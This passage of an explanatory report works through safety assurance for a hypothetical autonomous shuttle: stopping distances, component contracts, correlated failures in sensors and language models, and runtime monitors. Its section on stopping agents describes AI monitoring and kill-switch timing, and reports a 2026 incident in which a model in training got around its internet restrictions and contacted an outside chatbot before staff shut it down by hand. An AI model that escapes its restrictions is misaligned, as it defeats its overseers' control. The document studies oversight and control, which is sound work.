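Suppose the shuttle travels at 8 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows by 4 metres per second every second. These illustrative figures match the reaction time and wet-road braking in the earlier crosswalk example. The shuttle needs

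8 × 0.5 + 8² / (2 × 4) = 4 + 8 = 12 metres to stop.

If the camera network overstates distance by at most 2 metres, it is enough to brake when the estimate falls to 14 metres, because the true distance is then at least 12.

Reachability analysis does the same for ranges instead of single values. Engineers start with every state the shuttle might be in, work out every state that could follow, and check that none of them is a collision. Suppose the camera's error is at most 2 metres in either direction, the delay is between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, and the shuttle slows by 4 to 5 metres per second every second:

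| Moment | True distance to the obstacle | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate reaches 14 m | 12 to 16 m | 8 m/s |
| The brakes start to act | 8 to 12.8 m | 8 m/s |
| One second later | 2 to 7.3 m | 3 to 4 m/s |
| The shuttle stops | 0 to 6.4 m | 0 m/s |

In the worst case the shuttle stops with nothing to spare, so a sensible team would brake a little earlier.

Over a long drive this method becomes harder. The software has to widen the ranges slightly at each step to stay on the safe side, and the excess builds up until the final range includes collisions that could never happen. One alternative is to find a set of safe states that the shuttle can't leave. Here the set could be all states in which the distance d and speed v satisfy

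d ≥ 0.5v + v²/8.

At 8 metres per second this again gives 12 metres. If the team proves that the set contains no collision states and that no permitted step leads out of it, the result holds for a drive of any length. For more complicated systems, researchers train a network to describe the safe set and then verify that network. The 2026 competition had 12 such instances, for control tasks with two to six variables. α,β-CROWN proved six of them and found counterexamples to the other six.

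The camera is the hardest part to include, because nobody has an equation for what a street looks like. In another competition benchmark, researchers replaced the street with a second network, which generates a picture of a vehicle when given its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. They connected this generator to the network that estimates the distance, and the goal was to prove that the estimate always stays close to the distance given. Out of 21 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. The shuttle needs nearly this property, but the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, which leaves out many things that appear on real streets.

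### Contracts between the parts

A single proof about the whole shuttle would be very large, and the team would have to redo it after every change. Assume-guarantee contracts divide the work. Each contract states what a part may assume and what it must then guarantee:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | The obstacle is in view | The estimate is at most 2 m too high |
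| Brake rule | It receives the estimate | It requests full braking at 14 m or less |
| Brakes | Speed is at most 8 m/s | They act within 0.5 s and slow the shuttle by at least 4 m/s every second |

Together, these imply that the shuttle stops in time for a stationary obstacle that is in view early enough. If the company replaces the camera network with one that meets the same 2-metre limit, it has to recheck only the camera's contract.

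Writing the contracts down also exposes gaps in the calculation. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the shuttle moves 0.8 metres between them. If the half-second delay doesn't include the wait for the next picture, the shuttle has to start braking at 14.8 metres. The contracts also don't cover glare. At this speed, the shuttle would travel 3.2 metres too far during the 0.4-second delay from the crosswalk example.

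No team can guarantee that a learned component will always meet its contract, so the guarantee needs a probability. Suppose the camera breaks its contract on at most one approach in 10,000 and the brakes break theirs on at most one in a million, while the team has proved the brake rule outright. The chance that at least one contract fails is then at most

0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101.

This sum, known as the union bound, is valid even if the two failures tend to happen together, which makes it safer than multiplying probabilities. It applies only when the system needs every part to work, so it doesn't cover a system in which a backup takes over when another part fails.

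If each shuttle makes one such approach an hour, the fleet makes 2 million a year, and a contract could fail on up to 202 of them. The city's target allows an average of 0.2 fatal events a year, so the bound is enough to meet the target only if at most about one contract failure in 1,000 is fatal.

Whether that is plausible depends on how badly the contract fails. If the estimate is 2.5 metres too high instead of 2, the shuttle reaches the obstacle at 2 metres per second, about the speed of a brisk walk. If the estimate is 10 metres too high, the shuttle hits the obstacle at full speed, before the brakes act. A yes-or-no contract does not distinguish between these failures. The team should probably write a second contract for large errors, with a much lower permitted probability.

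### Combining proofs with tests

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts in this way. Some contracts have a formal proof, some have simulation test results, and others are assumptions that the user must justify. The tool then calculates a bound for the whole system and lists the evidence behind it.

The first example is automatic braking behind another car. The car has a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a learned component, and it uses the median of the three distances. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both manufacturers' conditions hold, the median can't be further from the truth than the less accurate of the radar and laser readings, whatever the camera reports. For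 example, if the radar reads 20.5 metres, the laser 19.6 and the camera 60, the median is 20.5.

Vin and colleagues proved this property of the median, along with a guarantee for a safety filter that overrides the speed controller and brakes whenever the car ahead seems too close. They needed no guarantee for the speed controller itself. The manufacturers' conditions held in 35% of the simulated scenes, so the tool could skip those and spend all its testing time on the other 65%.

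After eight hours, the tool showed with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the system without the manufacturers' guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% in the same time and with the same confidence. The combined method gave a higher bound in 15 minutes than testing without the guarantees did in eight hours.

In the second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind. Its sensors were within their guaranteed conditions in 53% of scenes, and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. This halved the permitted failure rate, which is about what one would expect from skipping half the tests.

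These results are good evidence for the method but not for the safety of any vehicle. A bound of 94.59% still permits a failure in about one case in 18. One percentage point of that failure rate comes from the brakes, which Vin and colleagues assumed work at least 99% of the time. Each artificial sensor took the true distance from the simulator and added an error, so the study never tested a real camera network.

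Skipping scenes to save time is justified only if the manufacturers' guarantees are true. If the radar's guarantee is false, so is the bound, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake because the tool skips the scenes that rely on that guarantee. The shuttle team should therefore test a sample of those scenes.

Writing the proofs used to be a large part of the work. Vin and colleagues wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time, but an AI coding assistant wrote the drone's in a few minutes. A separate program checks every proof, and the tool rather than the assistant generates the statements to prove, which reduces the risk of relying on AI-written proofs.

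### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to this approach is that a proof covers a mathematical model under a list of assumptions, and the real shuttle can differ from that model, even in its arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. More seriously, a proof about small pixel changes doesn't cover fog, mud on the lens or a bus painted with advertisements. It also applies only to pictures close to one particular photo, and the shuttle's camera will never take exactly that photo again. Vin and colleagues likewise state that their test results hold for the simulated system, and leave the difference from reality to future work.

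Defenders of proofs can reply that engineers can list the assumptions, measure how often they hold, and use software to monitor them in operation. This reply is convincing for the machinery, because the team can measure the shuttle's braking on a wet track with worn brakes and check the logs to see whether the delay ever exceeds half a second.

The reply is weaker for the camera. By the rule of three, the team needs 30,000 approaches without an error above 2 metres to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and those approaches must resemble the ones the shuttle will make in service. The lidar detector can catch some of the camera's errors, but not reliably in fog.

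Some assumptions are about other people. A child who steps out from behind a van 6 metres ahead breaks the assumption that the obstacle was in view early enough, and by then a monitor can't help. The city could address this by having the shuttle pass parked vans at 4 metres per second, since the calculation gives a stopping distance of only 2 + 2 = 4 metres at that speed.

The reply fails for assumptions that nobody has listed. Uber's software in Tempe did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A proof based on the same model could have been correct in every step without preventing the crash. Proof-checking software will reject a proof with a missing step, which reveals some forgotten assumptions, but it will accept a model of a street where people cross only at crosswalks. People who know the street have to find that mistake, which is a reason to compare the model with the hazard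 list before starting the proof.

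## Measuring whether components fail together

The shuttle carries a lidar detector partly to catch the pedestrians that the camera network misses. This works only if the two rarely miss the same person. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several components fail together because of something they share, and adding more backups may do little to prevent it. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

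### The covariance term

Suppose the camera network and the lidar detector each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. (All the shuttle figures in this section are illustrative.) If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million.

But pedestrians are harder to detect in some situations than in others. Let x be a situation, such as a child in dark clothes on a foggy evening. Let a(x) be the chance that the camera network misses a pedestrian in that situation, and b(x) the chance that the lidar detector does. Let E be the average over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs. The overall miss rates are then E[a] and E[b].

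Assume that within any one situation the two components miss independently. The chance that both miss is then a(x)b(x), and over all situations

P(both miss) = E[ab].

The covariance of a and b measures whether they tend to be high in the same situations:

Cov(a, b) = E[(a − E[a])(b − E[b])] = E[ab] − E[a]E[b].

Rearranging gives the central result:

P(both miss) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The first term is the value expected if the components fail independently. The covariance raises this value if the same situations are hard for both components, and lowers it if one component does well where the other does badly.

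Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the original form of this result for versions of a program drawn at random from those a population of programmers might write. All versions share one difficulty function, θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose version fails on input x. The covariance is then the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even programmers who don't communicate should be expected to write programs that fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the form for two different components, such as a program that writes code and another that checks it.

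For the shuttle, suppose that 90% of each component's misses happen in the worst 1% of conditions:

| | Worst 1% of conditions | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of each component | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Chance that both miss | 0.0081% | 0.00000001% |
| Contribution to the overall joint rate | 8.1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The joint miss rate is about 8.1 in 10 million, 81 times what it would be if the components failed independently. If each shuttle meets ten pedestrians an hour, the fleet meets 20 million a year. With independent failures, there would be one joint miss every five years, which would satisfy the city's target even if every joint miss were fatal. At the actual rate, there would be about 16 a year.

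Nearly all of those joint failures happen in the worst conditions, so improving either component's performance in ordinary weather would hardly change the joint failure rate. Keeping the shuttles off the road in the worst 1% of conditions would cut that rate to about one in 10 billion, provided somebody can recognise those conditions in time.

The factor of 81 could also be too low, because it assumes independence within the worst 1%. If some patches of fog blind both sensors and others blind neither, the joint rate is higher. It could reach one in 10,000 if both components missed exactly the same people.

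### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often summarise this dependence in one number. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and disable its backup too. If each component fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The shuttle's sensors have a β of about 0.8%, meaning that fewer than one in 100 of the camera network's misses are shared. Even so, the pair fails 81 times as often as it would if the misses were independent. With a β of 10%, it would fail about 1,000 times as often.

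The number is convenient, but it doesn't show where the overlap comes from. In the simplest version of the model, a common cause disables every backup, so a third sensor would leave the βp term unchanged. But in the table's conditions, a third sensor with the same miss rates would cut the joint rate about a hundredfold, because it would still catch 99.1% of pedestrians in the worst weather. Eckhardt and Lee objected to an earlier model for a similar reason. They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture a dependence that varies with the input.

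### One task, many programs

N-version programming applies the idea of backups to software. Several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment designed to test whether such versions fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

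The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was correct in 99% of cases. If the versions failed independently, we would expect two or more to fail together in about 126 cases, given their individual failure rates. They did so in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight versions failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle errors in geometry. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in every case where the second did. Shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

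The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The original paper claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than independent failures would predict, and accepted that it may still work.

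Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. More than half of these never failed in the million cases that followed. Programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

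The main cause was again a geometry error. The specification referred to the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a long, flat triangle. This error appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal versions. Among pairs of versions in different languages where both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same cases.

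Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed in 387 cases on average, while a majority vote of three failed in 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad version accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better versions can easily outvote it. Without that version, the single-version average is about 173, so voting did much less to prevent failures from the mistake that many versions shared.

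Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that voting can even make things worse. For three versions, the chance of a wrong majority on input x is

θ³ + 3θ²(1 − θ).

If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a majority vote among three independently written versions has a 65% chance of being wrong, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of versions grows. Majority voting makes a mistake less likely when fewer than half of programmers make it, and more likely when more than half do.

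### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models show the same pattern, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random choices. In a second collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

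Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and some answer keys contain mistakes. Plausible wrong answers explain the agreement well, but they don't make it safer. If the shuttle company used three models to check a plan, a mistake plausible enough for all three to accept would pass.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured what this costs. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers dropped programs that failed basic tests, took votes among groups of the rest, and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have given:

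| How the versions differ | Share of the possible gain, 3 versions | Share of the possible gain, 5 versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Adding versions from the same model was therefore a poor use of money. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Choosing which models to combine mattered much more. The pair with the least similar failures achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, which solved 98% of the problems for which its programs had passed the basic tests.

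When Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs, they found more overlap than the test results had suggested. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in newer models. It tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote cannot identify which model is right.

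Giving the weaker models the same weight as the best one explains at most part of the vote's result. If the 15 models had kept their individual scores and made their mistakes independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

The studies disagree about whether models fail together more as they improve. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even across companies and architectures. Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. These findings could both be right, because two strong models might seldom fail on the same question but give the same wrong answer whenever they do. How often both models fail matters most for a backup, while for a vote it also matters whether their wrong answers match.

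### What different vendors still share

Buying two components from two companies doesn't guarantee that their failures will differ. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no published connection between the two. In the Colombian test, the answers of Claude Opus 4.5 resembled those of Gemini 3.1 Pro more than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company as Opus. (Part of this is simply that two accurate models agree whenever both are right.)

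Vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) adds that nominally separate AI checkers may also share prompts, retrieval sources, tools and hosting. Adding a second vendor may change only one or two of these.

The shuttle team should therefore trace what each component depends on, including things that don't appear in its own design:

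| Shared item | What depends on it | How it could cause a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting bracket | Camera and lidar | A knock turns both sensors the same way |
| Clock | Camera, lidar and planner | All of them place a moving cyclist where she was a second ago |
| Base model | Planner and the model that reviews its plans | Both regard a dangerous plan as normal |
| Update server | Every shuttle | One faulty release reaches the whole fleet overnight |

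A real case of the last kind occurred on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes disrupted US transport, police and hospital systems at the same time, although these systems had little in common beyond the software they ran. A spare computer did not help if it had installed the same update. Nogueira and colleagues cite the outage to show how severe the consequences of software faults can be.

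Identical software doesn't by itself change the average number of accidents in a fleet, since that depends only on the rate for each shuttle. It does make accidents more likely to come in clusters. A fleet with a good record for three years could have five crashes on the first foggy morning after an update. The company can limit this by installing each release on 20 shuttles first, and by never updating the camera network and the lidar detector on the same day. (Stopping every shuttle at once because of a bad update would be a hazard too.)

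### Making failures less alike

The most direct remedy is to use sensors that work on different physical principles. A lidar detector supplies its own light, so darkness affects it less than it affects a camera. If the worst 1% of conditions for the camera network never overlapped with the worst 1% for the lidar detector, and their individual miss rates stayed the same as before, the joint miss rate would be about 1.9 in a billion, a fifth of what independence predicts. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing in 1989 that deliberately different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than independent ones in this way. However, fog degrades both sensors, so their worst conditions can overlap.

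For software, Ghanem recommends checks that don't come from training, such as code analysers, fixed rules and formal proofs. A proof checker shares no learned biases with the language model whose work it examines. But these tools cover only the faults their designers anticipated, and they can't show whether the specification itself is right.

Such a check can also inherit an error through its inputs. The shuttle's simple brake rule doesn't depend on the planner's reasoning, but if both get their distances from the camera network, one bad estimate makes both fail. The rule would be a much better backup if it took its distances from the lidar detector.

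A second model is a weaker remedy, though better than a second copy of the first. To find a way of choosing the second model, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a compression program to measure how many patterns pairs of models shared in their answers to open questions, beyond the mix of characters. They then measured shared mistakes on ten separate sets of questions, using a score where 0 means chance and 1 is the maximum. The score fell from 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 for the pairs that wrote least alike. The shuttle company could use this method to shortlist models, but even the most different pairs among the 38 models in the study shared more mistakes, on average, than chance would explain.

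A human reviewer's errors can also depend on the machine's. Ghanem predicts that a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict before making a judgement will repeat more of its errors, and cites indirect evidence. The remote operator should therefore describe the scene before learning what the planner proposes, and should see it through a different camera if possible. The earlier fault tree multiplied the chance of a wrong label by the chance of a wrong approval, which assumes that the two errors are independent. Both changes would make that calculation more accurate, though neither would fully justify it.

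How the system combines its components also matters. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that compared two programs to detect errors instead of using a majority vote to override them. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between the two programs controlling the slats and flaps made the system disconnect, and the crew could still land safely. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between the programs turned the signals red.

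The shuttle could similarly slow down whenever either sensor reports a person. It would then miss a pedestrian only if both sensors did. But it would also respond to false alarms from both, so it would stop in traffic more often, where a truck might hit it. This design also can't detect a mistake that both sensors make, so how often they make the same mistake still has to be measured.

### Counting shared misses on seeded faults

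Engineers can measure the overlap by planting faults whose correct answers they know. Ghanem proposes a ratio for a component that produces work and another that checks it:

ρ = the checker's miss rate on the producer's own faults ÷ its miss rate on faults from an independent source.

A ratio of 1 indicates that the components fail independently, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. Ghanem proposes this method but reports no experiments with it.

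Suppose the shuttle company adds a second language model to review the planner's decisions. The team could measure ρ like this:

1. Engineers write 500 dangerous plans themselves. The reviewer misses 50 of them, or 10%.
2. The team collects 500 dangerous plans that the planner produced in earlier searches. The reviewer misses 150, or 30%.
3. The ratio is 30/10 = 3.

Suppose the planner produces one dangerous plan in 10,000. If the reviewer's failures were independent of the planner's, about one plan in 100,000 would be dangerous and still get past the reviewer. The measured rate is three in 100,000. The team should also include safe plans in the test, because otherwise a reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

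A ratio of 3 could mean that the two models share a blind spot, or that the planner's mistakes are harder to recognise than the ones engineers invented. Giving both sets to an experienced driver would help to separate these explanations. If the driver also misses 30% of the planner's mistakes and 10% of the others, the problem is the difficulty of the cases, and replacing the reviewer with another vendor's model may not help. Either way, 30% is the figure to use in the safety case.

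Ghanem advises calculating the ratio separately for each kind of fault, since a checker can fail independently on one kind but not on another. The team should also repeat the measurement after every model update and keep the planted faults secret so that nobody tunes the system to them.

For the two sensors, the team can place dummy pedestrians in the worst conditions instead of waiting for those conditions to occur. In 100,000 such trials, each sensor would miss about 900 dummies. If the misses are independent within those conditions, both sensors would miss the same dummy in about eight trials. Finding 80 joint misses would show that some finer condition, perhaps thick fog with a dark coat, makes both sensors miss. The team then multiplies the joint miss rate by 0.01, because the worst conditions make up 1% of use. Trials in random conditions would need about 10 million dummies to produce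 eight joint misses.

This saving depends on the team knowing which conditions are worst. If it has overlooked one, such as wet snow sticking to both lenses, the trials will give a figure that is too low. Only a record of ordinary driving could reveal the error. By the rule of three, the fleet would need to meet 300 million pedestrians without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that both sensors miss the same pedestrian no more than once in 100 million encounters. That would take 15 years.

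Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded for this reason that nobody can justify independence by experiment at the reliability that life-critical systems need. They also refused to assume independence, because the informal arguments for it were too weak. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, were more positive about using diverse versions. They saw clear evidence that diverse versions are somewhat more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much, and they considered the dependence in any particular system hard to assess.

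Without a measurement, the city can be sure only that two components fail together no more often than the better one fails alone. For these sensors, that means up to one joint miss in 10,000, or 2,000 a year across the fleet. A supplier who claims one in 100 million is relying on the sensors failing independently, so the city should ask to see the trials that support this.

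## Limiting harm while the system is running

Some failures will get past the searches, estimates and proofs, so engineers add parts that monitor the system in service and intervene when it goes wrong. Where engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, Bloomfield and Rushby advise adding a second component, which they call a guard, to check its behaviour during operation. Engineers must be able to give strong assurance for the guard. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards in the company and government AI safety frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, and Bloomfield and Rushby objected that this leaves the model to guard against its own failures.

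### A fallback that takes over in time

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. For the shuttle it would consist of:

- the vision-language planner, which drives well but which nobody has verified;
- a fallback controller, a short verified program that brakes to a stop;
- a monitor, also verified, that decides which of the two has control.

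The company can make the planner as complicated as it likes and replace it every month, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Call a state recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can still reach safety. It isn't enough for the monitor to check that the present state is recoverable, since the next state may not be. The rule has to be:

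leave the planner in control only if every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable.

Suppose the shuttle is travelling towards an obstacle at 6 metres per second. With the delay and braking from the earlier stopping-distance calculation, the fallback needs 7.5 metres. But suppose also that the monitor checks only twice a second, and that the planner can add 2 metres per second to the speed every second. By the next check the shuttle could have covered 3.25 metres and reached 7 metres per second, at which it needs 9.6 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at

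3.25 + 9.6 = about 12.9 metres.

With ten checks a second, the distance falls to 8.5 metres, so a faster monitor interferes less with the planner. (These figures are illustrative and assume that the monitor knows the distance exactly.)

Uber's self-driving car in Tempe relied on its operator as the last fallback, but the warning came too late for any driver to stop.

The monitor also needs a stricter rule for handing control back. If the planner regained control as soon as the state became recoverable, the two controllers might alternate several times a second. The team could require the shuttle to stand still with a clear road ahead for five seconds before the planner regains control.

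A guard works best when a few simple measurements are enough to define safety. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear plants, whose protection systems limit pressure, temperature and flow instead of sensing the core in detail. For the shuttle, distance and speed are enough when the hazard is an obstacle. No such simple measurement shows whether a school bus is unloading children, so the fallback protects much better against collisions than against passing a bus that is unloading.

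### Monitors for unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of monitor is meant to detect inputs unlike those in the training data. It might compare the camera network's internal activity on the current picture with its activity on training pictures, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Because the alarm measures unfamiliarity rather than error, it may go off when the network labels a strange scene correctly, and may fail to go off when the network mistakes an ordinary-looking school bus for a truck.

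The threshold sets the balance between missed alarms and false ones. Suppose each shuttle meets one new scene a minute, or 120 million a year across the fleet, and one scene in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar. Two illustrative settings might give:

| Setting | Unfamiliar scenes missed | Missed per year | Familiar scenes flagged | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5% | 600 | 1% | 1.2 million |
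| Tolerant | 40% | 4,800 | 0.01% | 12,000 |

The sensitive setting misses far fewer unfamiliar scenes, but more than 99% of its alarms are false. Each shuttle would stop or call an operator unnecessarily about every 100 minutes. People tend to start ignoring alarms when so many are false, and companies tend to add delays, as Uber did.

### Conformal safety shields

Unlike a monitor of this kind, conformal prediction offers a guarantee about how often it is right, by having the network return a set of possible labels instead of its single best guess.

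Suppose the team has 99 labelled pictures that the camera network didn't see in training. For each picture, the team calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th, which might be 0.8. For each new picture, the network then returns every label that scores 0.8 or less, meaning a probability of at least 20%.

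If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set includes the correct label. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

P(the set contains the truth) ≥ 1 − α.

A conformal safety shield uses this set to restrict the system, allowing an action only if it is acceptable for every label in the set. If the network gives "parked truck" 70%, "stopped school bus" 25% and "van" 5%, the set contains the truck and the bus. Passing would be acceptable for a truck but not for a bus, so the shuttle has to wait. In the earlier example, where the network chose only the most likely label, the shuttle drove past.

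The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new pictures is equally likely. This assumption fails if the old pictures were taken in summer and the shuttle now drives in snow. The 95% is also an average over all pictures, so the rate could be 99% in sunshine and 60% in fog.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues tested such a shield in a simulation of an airplane taxiing along a centre line, with a small wheeled robot in place of the airplane. A network estimated the robot's position and heading from camera images, and the shield limited the robot's choice of left, right or straight ahead. Raising the guarantee from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. It also produced larger sets, so the shield more often ruled out every action and the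 robot got stuck. At 95%, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with an ordinary shield that used the network's best guess. At the two higher settings, it got stuck so often that it was less likely to finish than with the ordinary shield.

They also proved a bound for a robot that always knows its true state, starts safely and never gets stuck. If λ is the risk that the shield tolerates for each action, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

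1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

This bound is weak unless λ is tiny. At λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, it allows a 96% chance of failure within 30 steps. Reducing that chance to below 1% would require a λ of about 0.0003.

Scarbro and colleagues leave to future work the safety guarantee for a robot that can misread its camera. One difficulty is that the shield changes where the robot goes, and so which pictures it sees. They calibrated the network on pictures from random positions, so even the 95% may not hold once the shield is running. The experiments are still a fair demonstration that a shield can turn some crashes into stops, at least in simulation.

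### How long it takes to stop an agent

A software agent can do harm with every action it takes, such as deleting a file or sending an email. If it takes irreversible actions at a steady rate, then

harm before the stop = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to execute).

OpenAI has published figures for all three times. For the execution time, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing anything for that job, so stopping a job doesn't depend on its own code responding to an instruction. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the software refuses all requests if Control Room becomes unavailable. The system covers research jobs but not the public service, which has separate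 controls. OpenAI attributes the 35 seconds to a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests, and is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The other two times are much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the activity.

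In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI on the "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

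Here is what these times would mean for an imaginary agent that takes ten irreversible actions a minute:

| Case | Detect | Decide | Execute | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August targets with Control Room | 30 min | 30 min | 35 s | about 606 |
| September incident | 15 min | about 150 min, including the manual stop | – | about 1,650 |
| Same alert with an automatic stop | 15 min | 0 | 35 s | about 156 |

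Cutting the 35 seconds to zero would prevent about six actions, while removing the human decision in the September case would prevent about 1,500. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitor can now order a stop itself, depending on how serious the problem is. A false alarm may therefore interrupt a legitimate job. OpenAI tries to limit false alarms by running cheap detectors on everything and passing suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

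A company can also lower the rate of irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access, which prevents many of the harmful actions they could take before anyone reacts. A company can also delay actions. If the shuttle company held every timetable change by an agent for two hours before publishing it, staff who stopped the agent within an hour could cancel all its changes.

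The formula is least useful when a single action does most of the damage. If an agent publishes a password in its first minute, stopping it afterward does not undo the harm. Cutting off a model's output also does not end a program that the model has already started on another computer.

### Circuit breakers

After the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which automatically halt all trading when a major index falls too far. On 6 May 2010 a large sale of futures contracts helped set off a rapid fall in share prices. Automated trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, and human investors who sold in alarm made the fall worse. At the lowest point the Dow Jones index was down more than 9%, and about $1 trillion of market value had temporarily disappeared.

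The fall did not reach the threshold for a market-wide halt. Regulators responded with circuit breakers for individual shares, which at first stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The 10% threshold is crude, but the exchange can apply it at once, without finding out who or what caused the movement.

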